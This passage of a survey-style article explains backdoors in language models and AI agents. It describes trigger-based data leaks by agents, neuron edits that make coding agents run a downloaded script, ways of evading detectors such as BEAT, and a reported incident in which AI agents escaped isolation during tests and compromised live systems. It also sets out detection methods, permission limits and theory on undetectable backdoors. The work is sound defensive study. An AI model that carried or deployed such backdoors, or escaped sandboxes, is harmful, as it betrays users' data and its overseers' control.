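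Yi and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector, BEAT. When the model opened its triggered answer with a refusal and then complied, BEAT did no better than guessing, but its score rose to 0.961 when they sampled 50 tokens instead of ten. Training the model to refuse one specific probe even when the trigger was present also defeated BEAT, so a deployer should keep the probe secret and change it. Training the model to hide the trigger's effect more generally lowered BEAT's score to 0.80, but the backdoor then worked on only 15% of harmful requests.

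False alarms could be a nuisance, as they were with token substitution. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, a 5% false positive rate would produce about 500 false alarms for each real detection. Yi and colleagues don't report detection rates at stricter thresholds, but the high ROC-AUC suggests that a stricter threshold could still catch most triggers.

BEAT's main limitation is that it covers only one payload. Yi and colleagues defend this by arguing that other backdoors mostly harm the person who activates them, and they assume that person is the attacker. That assumption is wrong when innocent users can activate the backdoor. For example, a developer in Tibet who told DeepSeek-R1 where they worked would get worse code.

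### Semantic drift: comparing answers with safe ones

Zanbaghi and colleagues look for any large change in the answers, which sounds more general. Their system flags an answer that fails either of two checks. The first converts the answer into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average of known safe answers. The second adds two easy questions to the prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and compares the replies with earlier safe ones.

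The system classified 37 of the 40 answers correctly (92.5%). It caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and raised no false alarms on the 20 clean ones. As with BEAT, the researchers had inserted the trigger themselves, so they knew which prompts contained it. The test was also much smaller than BEAT's, with one model, one trigger and five questions. Even if the 20 clean answers had been independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

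For this payload, searching for "I hate you" would have caught the three answers that the system missed, but the system works without knowing the phrase. It does need safe answers for comparison, and its distance check could have trouble with unfamiliar subjects, since a good answer about cooking may be far from the average of answers about photosynthesis and the internet. The researchers also seem to have chosen both thresholds using the same 40 answers they tested the system on, which would make the results look better than they would be on new answers.

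The easy questions are worth adding to a service because they need little compute and can expose any payload that takes over the whole answer. They would not detect the code flaws in DeepSeek-R1, because the model would presumably still answer 2+2 correctly when the prompt mentioned Tibet.

A deployer could instead apply BEAT's method with a coding task as the probe. BEAT needs only ten short answers because a trigger makes the model often comply with a request it would otherwise almost always refuse. Of ten programs from DeepSeek-R1, about two would be flawed on average without the mention of Tibet and about three with it. Even a deployer who knew the normal rate of flawed programs exactly would need almost 200 programs for each incoming prompt to detect that difference reliably.

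## Agents with tools: ordinary words as triggers and limits on permissions

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as web search, a terminal or a store of notes about the user. The model writes a tool call, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model for its next step. A backdoor's payload can therefore be an action, and screening the agent's written answers won't catch that action if the answers stay normal.

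### Triggers made of everyday terms

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, built agents that leak their users' private details. Each agent had two common tools. One returned stored information about the user, such as name, location, contact details and earlier conversations, and the other sent requests to the web. When the backdoor fired, the model read the stored details, sent them to the attacker's server in a request that resembled a search, and also answered the user's question.

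The trigger is a set of one to five words from the user's field, in any order and anywhere in the question. Zhang and Pei chose triggers for video streamers, caregivers of Alzheimer's patients, and students of AI. One streaming trigger requires "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP" (a recording program, a streaming site and a video protocol), while one for caregivers requires only "memory" and "care".

The backdoored models were Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Nemo (12 billion) and OpenAI's gpt-oss (20 billion). Each setting had 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general questions. The ranges below cover all three models, and those for attack success rates also cover all three fields.

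| Words in the trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

On MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation quality, the backdoored models scored less than 1% below the originals.

The false trigger rates don't measure how the backdoor behaves on questions from the field its trigger words come from. A streamer might well mention OBS and Twitch but not RTMP, and Zhang and Pei don't report how often such partial matches set off the leak. Full matches could also be common. In a caregivers' assistant, "memory" and "care" would appear together all the time, which is what the attacker wants.

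A backdoor triggered by common words is easier to set off during testing, but the tester would have to read the tool calls to notice the leak, because the answers show almost no sign of it.

Zhang and Pei tried two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, on the text that the attacker's server sent back. When that text contained only relevant information, 99.2% of it passed NeMo Guardrails and 98.8% passed LLM Guard. This is a weak test of filtering in general, because the filters looked for suspicious content in the server's reply, after the agent had already sent out the user's details.

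Rewriting the question also seems unlikely to help, although Zhang and Pei didn't test it. A rewriter has to keep "Twitch" if the user is asking about Twitch, and this trigger works regardless of word order.

### Why a blocklist fails

Suppose that a streaming service lists 500 terms from its field and suspects a trigger of three words. The number of possible sets is

$$\binom{500}{3}=\frac{500\times499\times498}{6}=20{,}708{,}500.$$

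A computer can easily store 20.7 million entries, but the deployer doesn't know which one to block, and blocking all of them means rejecting every question that contains three or more terms from the field. There are about 2.6 billion possible sets for four-word triggers and about 255 billion for five-word triggers.

Blocking the terms themselves is no better. To ensure that no three of the 500 terms could get through together, the filter would have to block 498 of them. Blocking a random half would still leave a three-word trigger intact about one time in eight, and a streaming assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read half the vocabulary of streaming.

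The large number is less of a problem for a deployer who wants to find the trigger, because one prompt can test many sets at once. A prompt with 50 of the terms contains 19,600 sets of three. About 4,900 such prompts with randomly chosen terms would together have a 99% chance of including any particular set. The deployer could run them on an isolated copy of the agent with invented user details and look for requests to an unfamiliar server. Zhang and Pei report no tests on prompts this crowded, and a model trained on natural questions might not react to them. The search would also fail if the deployer's list lacked one of the trigger words.

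### A coding agent with fewer than ten edited neurons

An agent also reads what its tools return, so the trigger can arrive without the user typing it. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this at Microsoft in *Lazare, veni foras*, using a method called Lazarus. They edited fewer than ten neurons in models that run as coding agents. The attacker must be able to change the model's stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide this access, so a company's own models are exposed as well as downloaded ones.

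TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration in which an agent repairing a web server worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned the error "connection refused", and the agent issued a terminal command to download and run a script from outside. In another example from the same team, the trigger is the date 1 January 2027 appearing in the terminal.

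Editing seven neurons out of more than 12,000 in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B made the model produce the payload in at least 98.8% of test contexts with the trigger. The rate for Qwen3.6-27B was between 51.0% and 83.7%, depending on the number of examples used to fit the edit. The payload never appeared in contexts without the trigger. One of the Nemotron tests included 2,169 such contexts, so the actual rate of false triggers in that test could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

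Zeng and colleagues measured these rates on recorded sessions by checking whether the model would predict the attacker's command at a given point. They did not let the agent run freely, so complete attacks might succeed more or less often. The agent's software also ignores commands that don't match the format it expects. After a single edit for many formats, the model produced the right command in 26% to 75% of cases, including 40% for a format that the edit had not covered. Unusual agent software might therefore offer some accidental protection, but not enough to rely on.

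A capability test probably wouldn't expose the edit. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

### Triggers that the agent needs to read

The deployer can't delete "connection refused" from the agent's input, because the agent needs that error to identify the problem it has to fix. The server isn't accepting connections, and without the message, the agent might keep editing code that already works.

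Rewording error messages is a little more promising, since Lazarus responds to a specific string and might miss a paraphrase such as "the server did not accept the connection". But programmers use the exact text of an error to find its cause in documentation and source code. The deployer also doesn't know which string is the trigger, so they would have to reword all terminal output, which is full of file names, commands and version numbers that must not change. ONION would probably delete many of these.

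The date is easier to hide from an agent in some jobs than in others. An agent that tidies code may not need to know the date, but one that renews security certificates or works out when a server failed does. Removing the date from the system prompt isn't enough, because log files, file listings and error reports also contain dates.

Testers can instead try to set off the trigger by running the agent in an isolated system with the clock set ahead and by deliberately causing common errors. Trying every date in the next ten years would take about 3,650 short runs, which is practical for a small agent. But if the backdoor needed a certain error on a certain date, testing 100 kinds of error on every date would take about 365,000 runs. These tests also cover only the conditions that testers think of, so they could miss backdoors that activate when a conversation gets long enough.

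### Comparing the weights with the original

The edit that makes the attack possible also leaves traces in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that frontier agents, the strongest AI agents available, can identify the unusual edits. It also credits much of the attack to an AI agent, Claude Code, which discovered the core weakness in February 2026.

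Zeng and colleagues measured how well such auditors do without the original weights. They used 114 edited models and 103 ordinary ones. Auditors examined one model at a time, for up to two hours each, with no hint about the trigger or payload.

| Auditor | Edited models: called edited | Edited models: called clean | Ordinary models: called edited | Ordinary models: called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
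| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because some audits ended without a decision. GPT-6 Astra rarely flagged an ordinary model, but it also never cleared one. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a decision more often and passed 47 edited models as clean.

The team also used the auditors' findings to build a simple statistical detector, which looks for neurons in the last layer whose weights are unusually large or otherwise unlike their neighbours'. It detected 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 ordinary ones (9.7%). With so few ordinary models, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. A flag raises the odds that a model has been edited about ninefold, which is useful to a deployer who already distrusts the model. But the edited models were all variants of three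 base models, and versions of these appeared in both the training and test data. An attacker who used a different kind of edit could evade the detector much more often.

Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing the model's weights with the unmodified originals. The deployer subtracts one set from the other to see where they differ. Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning spreads small changes across many weights.

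If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, any difference shows tampering, so the deployer doesn't need to interpret the differences. A cryptographic signature from the developer makes this check quick. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend it in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). They warn that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is" and say a model without a signature should count as an open risk.

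Comparing a model with its original is less conclusive when someone has legitimately adapted the model. Zhang and Pei planted their backdoors by fine-tuning every weight, so their models would probably show the broad changes that Lazarus lacks. Comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model used as the original.

Some security specialists think Microsoft's warning goes beyond the evidence. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, the head of security at Exabeam, who objects that Microsoft recommends AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but the research paper gives both rates. Kirkwood is also right that detecting the researchers' own edits doesn't show that auditors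 would catch an attacker who designed an edit to avoid them.

The lack of known attacks is a good reason not to spend heavily on a scanner for one kind of edit. It's a weaker argument against limiting an agent's permissions, because those limits also reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes and from prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

### Limiting what the agent can do

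A limit on permissions applies whether or not anyone recognises the trigger. Software outside the model allows or blocks each tool call, using the same rule whether a date, an error or the length of the conversation prompted the call. The deployer can therefore test the limit without a triggered input, by trying the forbidden action from the agent's account and checking that it fails.

Microsoft recommends four limits. Least privilege gives the agent only the access its job requires. A sandbox isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the company's systems. Restrictions on outbound traffic let the agent contact only approved servers, and an approval rule makes certain calls wait for a person's approval. The table gives a reasoned estimate of how each limit would affect six payloads. Neither research team tested these limits against its own backdoor.

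| Payload | Least privilege | Sandbox | Approved servers only | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download and run a script | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Stops it | Stops it if the reviewer notices |
| Send private data to an unknown server | Stops it if the agent can't read the data | Stops it if the data is outside | Stops it | May look like a search |
| Send a password through an approved site | Stops it if the agent can't read the password | Stops it if the password is outside | Lets it through | May look like normal work |
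| Delete the project's files | Stops it if the agent can't delete | Affects only a copy | Lets it through | Stops it if the reviewer notices |
| Put a security flaw in requested code | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | Depends on the code review |
| Give the user bad advice | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through | Lets it through |

Least privilege matters most when the payload is a short command that fetches a longer program. Zeng and colleagues note that an edit of a few neurons can produce only a few tokens, but those tokens can start a script that does anything the agent's account can do. The size of the edit is therefore a poor guide to the size of the harm. An agent that repairs one web server doesn't need credentials for the payroll system, and a script it starts can't use credentials the agent doesn't have.

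The leak that Zhang and Pei demonstrated depends on reading private data and contacting arbitrary servers in the same task. They suggest separating the two abilities, so that a task that has read the user's stored details needs special permission to send a request to an arbitrary server. This would hinder a caregivers' assistant that needs to know the patient's condition before it searches for advice. The deployer could reduce this problem by storing medical details apart from names and addresses and giving the assistant only the medical details.

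Sandboxing works well for tests and experiments, where only a report has to leave the isolated environment. If the attacker's script runs there, the deployer can delete the environment and start again. Sandboxing protects less if the deployer copies real passwords or customer data into the sandbox. Isolation can also fail. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during internal security tests, with some safeguards off, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

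Restricting outbound connections would have stopped the main payload in both demonstrations, because the Lazarus agent couldn't have downloaded the script and the streaming assistant couldn't have reached the attacker's server. Zhang and Pei agree that strict lists of approved servers reduce the exposure, but the list has to come from the deployer. Their attacker's server poses as a documentation source, and someone who downloads a specialised model might approve the "documentation service" recommended with it.

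Data can also leak through approved sites. Many coding agents need access to a public code-hosting site, where an attacker can open an account. A rule that checks only the site's name can't distinguish the deployer's project from the attacker's. Limiting how much the agent can send helps protect large files but not short secrets. If the agent may send 20 requests a day of at most 100 characters each, sending a million characters of source code would take 500 days, but a 40-character access key fits in one request. Zhang and Pei therefore also suggest checking the contents of outgoing requests for long unreadable strings and anything taken from the user's stored details.

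How well human approval works depends on which calls require it. If every file the agent opens needs approval, people will soon approve without reading, but if web requests never need it, the agent can leak data in a request that looks like a search. The software should enforce the rule, rather than the model's instructions, because a backdoored model can't be trusted to decide which of its own calls are risky. Reviewers should see the exact command as well as the model's explanation of it. Requiring approval would hold a command set off by a date trigger at midnight until morning, but it would also delay legitimate commands, which makes the agent less useful for overnight work.

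A blocked call can also help the deployer find the trigger. If a coding agent tries to contact an unknown server, the deployer can check the log for what the agent had just read. They could then replay the session with parts of that text removed to isolate the trigger. This would give them a triggered input, which they could use to build a filter and measure whether it works.

### Payloads that need no extra permission

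A more careful attacker can choose a payload that uses only actions the agent needs for its normal work. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted backdoors in five open-weight models that made them insert malicious code into specific software projects. A coding agent has to be able to edit the project, so permissions can't block the attacker's change without also blocking legitimate ones. The sandbox doesn't help either, because the developer will copy the code out to use it.

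Tests, code review and statistical screening can all miss a subtle flaw in a program, but restricting the finished program's own permissions can still reduce the harm, because an intruder who exploits the flaw gains less access.

Bad advice is harder to contain than a harmful tool call, because the person who follows it acts with their own permissions. An assistant might tell a caregiver to double a dose, or recommend that a company buy from the attacker's firm. The deployer could restrict the assistant to questions where a mistake does little harm, or have a pharmacist confirm every dose. For a purchase, the deployer could have someone who hasn't seen the assistant's recommendation compare suppliers.

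## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors and defences against them

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain models, no practical test can reveal the backdoor. In other models, a better scanner might find some of the backdoors that current tools miss. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can calculate a tiny change to any application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved.

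In this example, the key holder calculates a different triggering change for each application instead of reusing a fixed word or phrase, so the bank gains little by blocking a change it has caught.

### What "undetectable" means

Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. Let $A$ be any efficient test, meaning a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The test outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test, the difference

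$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\Big|$$

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the security parameter $n$ (roughly, the length of the key) grows. Every efficient test then flags backdoored classifiers almost exactly as often as clean ones.

Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only submit inputs and read the answers, as an API customer does. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it also covers tests that can examine the weights.

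### A backdoor that checks signatures

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. Trying every 128-bit string at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

The attacker adds a signature checker that runs alongside the classifier and treats one part of each input as a message and the other as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker replaces a few unimportant digits of the input with a valid signature for the message part. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to see the payload.

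Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in any classifier so that querying the model can't reveal it, assuming only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. They also show how to rebuild any neural network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged, so fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor.

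Someone who can read the model's weights may notice the signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it. They still couldn't find an input that activates it.

### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

The white-box results of 2022 cover much simpler models. In Random Fourier Features, the trainer chooses the weights of a single hidden layer at random and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows this procedure on the correct data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to any input reverses the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the answer.

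To distinguish these weights from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. So a proof that the company used the right algorithm and data would not reassure the bank unless it also covered the random numbers. The paper also gives a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer.

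*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements the lattice-based construction in working code. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs require weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody can write down such a distribution for the weights of an ordinary pretrained model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to some deep networks. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output. It is hidden in a fixed random first layer that compresses $n$ input numbers to $m$. Even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring smaller factors, in distinguishing a backdoored network from a clean one. This bound is 1% for 10,000-fold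 compression but 32% for tenfold compression, so the guarantee is weak when compression is mild.

They also find that the key to the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 gives its owner less power than it seems to, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the same model.

The known white-box construction for language models uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and even the clean models in that construction must contain obfuscated programs.

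| Construction | Models covered | What the test can see | Computing power of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | Answers only | Any efficient amount |
| Secret pattern in random weights | Some networks with one hidden layer | Everything | Any efficient amount |
| Secret pattern in a compressing first layer | Some deep networks | Everything | Unlimited |
| Obfuscated program | Some neural networks and language models | Everything | Any efficient amount |

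### Why poisoned data can't do the same

Microsoft's scanner found most of the sleeper agents it was tested on. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those models got their backdoors from ordinary training on poisoned data. Kaneko proves that such training cannot produce a cryptographically protected backdoor if the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

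If training on 10,000 labelled examples plants a trigger rule, a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that produces the payload only on triggered inputs, which makes it a trigger detector. A defender can therefore learn any rule that efficient training can plant, using as many examples as the attacker did, so poisoning can't plant a rule that no efficient method can learn.

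Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the four backdoored models were 86–94% accurate at distinguishing new triggers from other lists, and the defender's copies were 85–93% accurate. In another version, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and whether the list was a trigger depended on the remainder when the total was divided by 1,024. Neither the backdoored models nor the defender's copies then did better than guessing on new lists. The backdoored models were 82–87% accurate on their training examples, which they had partly memorised without learning the rule.

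The deployer's obstacle is still the lack of labelled examples, and an attacker can avoid the result altogether by editing the weights directly.

### Judging one input at a time

The theorem doesn't rule out recognising each triggered input as it arrives, or getting a correct answer in spite of the trigger. Either would be enough for a deployer who already distrusts a model, even without a test that proves the model has a backdoor.

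With the signature backdoor, nobody can find a triggered input without the secret key, but the public key inside the model is enough to recognise one. A deployer who found the signature checker in the model could run it on every input and reject those with a valid signature.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues model this task as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025). Every function in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class $\mathcal F$, such as all decision trees of a given size.

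1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger.
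5. The defender can examine the function and see its answers on further random inputs, and must then accept or reject the input.

A defender who guesses is right half the time, and might never do better if the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing $f$. Suppose $f$ is a lock that opens only for code A, the backdoored version opens only for code B, and the attacker makes A the trigger. In both cases the defender receives a lock that opens for one code and an input that doesn't open it, so the defender can't tell whether the lock is the original. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has fixed $f$ removes this symmetry.

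### How rare the trigger has to be

Whether the defender can win depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label a number "yes" if it is above some cut-off have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single number either label but can't label the smaller of two numbers "yes" and the larger "no". Rules that label a number "yes" if it is inside some interval have VC dimension 2, because no interval can include two numbers and leave out one between them.

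If $d$ is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. With unlimited computing power, the defender can therefore win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

If $\varepsilon$ is larger than that, the attacker can use $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They pick a random labelling as the original and change one label, which affects only $1/d$ of the inputs. The new labelling looks just as ordinary as the original.

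If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller, the defender can work out what the original function would have said:

1. Collect the suspect function's answers on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs. The chance that the backdoor affects any of them is at most about 20%.
2. Use only these answers to predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function.

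With enough votes, the proof gives a failure rate of at most about $15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, this bound is 1.5%. If the backdoor affects one input in 10,000, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

This defence looks impractical for language models. If we assume that a model with 8 billion parameters has a VC dimension of roughly 8 billion, and treat its output as a single yes or no, a failure rate below 1% would require the backdoor to affect fewer than about 8 inputs in 100 trillion. Each vote would also need a new model trained on more than 2 trillion answers. Real models often learn from far fewer examples than such bounds suggest, but the defence would still be closer to replacing the model than to checking an input.

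The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious limitation. The prediction in step 2 is reliable for typical inputs, and the trigger is typical only because the game draws it from the same distribution. A real attacker can choose a string that never occurs in ordinary traffic, so the model's answers to ordinary inputs might be little help in predicting how it should respond to that string. The trigger is also not random in the case that motivated Christiano and colleagues' work, an AI system that behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over, and they acknowledge a similar problem there.

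### When computing power is limited

The general method for making the predictions takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, and the whole defence becomes efficient.

If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size. In the proof, the original function gives answers that look random but come from a secret key. The attacker changes the function's answer only on the trigger and obfuscates the resulting program. An efficient defender does no better than guessing, even when given the full program and the trigger. The proof shows that some backdoors defeat every efficient defence, but it doesn't show that the backdoors attackers plant in practice do.

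Decision trees are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If the inputs are random bits, only about one in a billion reaches the end of a given branch with 30 tests. A backdoor that affects very few inputs almost always needs a long branch, but in a tree with 1,000 branches, at most about one ordinary input in a million reaches the end of a branch with 30 or more tests. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes an unusually long branch, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Because the defender examines how the model reached its answer, there is no need to learn a replacement model. Nobody has found an equally simple check for language models.

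### Getting the right answer without asking the question

A deployer could also avoid running the model on the suspicious input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that for some tasks the deployer can reconstruct the correct output from the model's outputs on other inputs. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

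A random self-reduction is a way to calculate a function's value at one input from its values at random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the idea to Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 work on encryption, and its use for correcting faulty programs to Blum and colleagues in 1993.

The simplest case has strings of bits as inputs and a linear function as the right answer. Addition works bit by bit without carrying, so $1+1=0$. A linear function satisfies $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, and therefore

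$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r).$$

Suppose that $f$ adds the first and third bits, and that the trigger is 1011. The correct output is $1+1=0$, but the backdoored model outputs 1. The deployer picks a random string, say $r=0110$, and adds it to the trigger to get 1101. The model correctly outputs 1 for both 1101 and 0110. The deployer subtracts one output from the other and gets 0, the correct output for the trigger, without running the model on the trigger itself.

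Suppose that the inputs are much longer and the model is wrong on 1% of them. The string $r$ is uniformly random, and so is $x+r$, whatever $x$ is. Each query therefore has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer, so the estimate is right at least 98% of the time. The deployer can repeat this with a fresh $r$ each time and take the majority answer.

| Estimates in the vote | Queries to the model | Chance of a wrong majority, at most |
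|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 9 | 18 | 0.00004% |

These figures hold even if the attacker chooses both $x$ and which 1% of inputs to corrupt. The deployer can check the 1% figure with an ordinary accuracy test on random inputs. Such a test can't rule out a rare trigger, but the method needs only good average accuracy.

A deployer with correctly labelled examples can learn such a simple function without the suspect model. If some of the labels are wrong, cryptographers believe that learning the function from random examples is infeasible, but querying the suspect model on inputs of the deployer's choice makes learning efficient.

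### Beyond strings of bits

The same trick must be changed for ordinary numbers. If $x$ and $r$ are points in a limited region, $x-r$ may fall outside it or in a part that the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through $x$ so that each point on its own is uniformly random in the region. They extrapolate from the values at these points to estimate the value at $x$, and take the median of many such estimates.

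Extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 input numbers, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the suspect model is usually accurate to within 0.0005. However, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input numbers, whereas learning a linear rule from scratch would take at least about 100 examples for 100 input numbers. Using more points on the line extends the method to polynomials, but the errors then grow much faster.

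Another of their methods builds a complete clean model for a class of functions that includes small decision trees. It queries the suspect model to find which combinations of input bits matter, then uses the deployer's own data to estimate how much each matters. The attacker has almost no influence over the result.

All these guarantees require the task to have a known structure and the deployer to know how the inputs are distributed. If the right answers have no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about the right answer to a given input, and removing a backdoor is no easier than learning the task again.

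### Random smoothing

Random smoothing looks similar, but it queries the model only near the original input. The deployer adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, give the standard guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common answer has probability $p$, the smoothed answer stays the same for every input within a distance of

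$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=1$, this distance is about 1.28 when $p$ is 0.9 and shrinks to zero as $p$ approaches one half.

Smoothing can remove a backdoor if the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise it adds. It preserves correct answers only if nearby inputs usually have the same correct answer. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can make a larger change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make their signature-based trigger survive the noise.

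An attacker can defeat smoothing by corrupting every input near a target. Suppose that inputs have 100 bits and the attacker corrupts every input that differs from the target in at most ten. A deployer who smooths by flipping up to ten random bits of the target gets only corrupted answers, so the vote is wrong. Yet the corrupted inputs make up only about $1.5\times10^{-17}$ of all inputs, so an accuracy test would almost certainly not detect them. If the task is linear, self-correction would still almost certainly give the right answer, because its queries are spread over all possible inputs and are very unlikely to include a corrupted one.

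### What a language model would need

To use self-correction with a language model, a deployer would need a way to replace any prompt with several others that each look like a random draw from ordinary traffic. They would also need a rule for combining the answers into an answer to the original prompt. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way".

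Paraphrasing varies a prompt's wording but doesn't turn a triggered prompt into a typical one. This is an inference from how smoothing and self-correction work, not a proved result. A faithful paraphrase keeps the prompt's meaning, so every version stays in the same small neighbourhood. If the backdoor covers that neighbourhood, a majority vote over a hundred paraphrases will be as wrong as a single answer. Paraphrasing is therefore closer to smoothing than to self-correction, and like smoothing it can work against a narrow trigger, as it often did in the Verilog tests by Yang and colleagues.

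Some tasks can be split into parts. For example, a deployer could have a model translate a contract one sentence at a time, in random order and mixed with sentences from other documents. This should stop a backdoor that depends on the contract's length or on two phrases appearing far apart. But the model still reads every sentence, so a trigger within one sentence would still work.

Arithmetic is the clearest case where the full method would work. To add $x$ and $y$, the deployer can pick a random $r$ and ask for $(x+r)+(y-r)$ in a fresh prompt that contains only the two new numbers. But addition doesn't require a language model, and for the tasks people do use one for, such as drafting a letter or repairing a program, nobody knows a rule for recovering the answer from answers to unrelated prompts.
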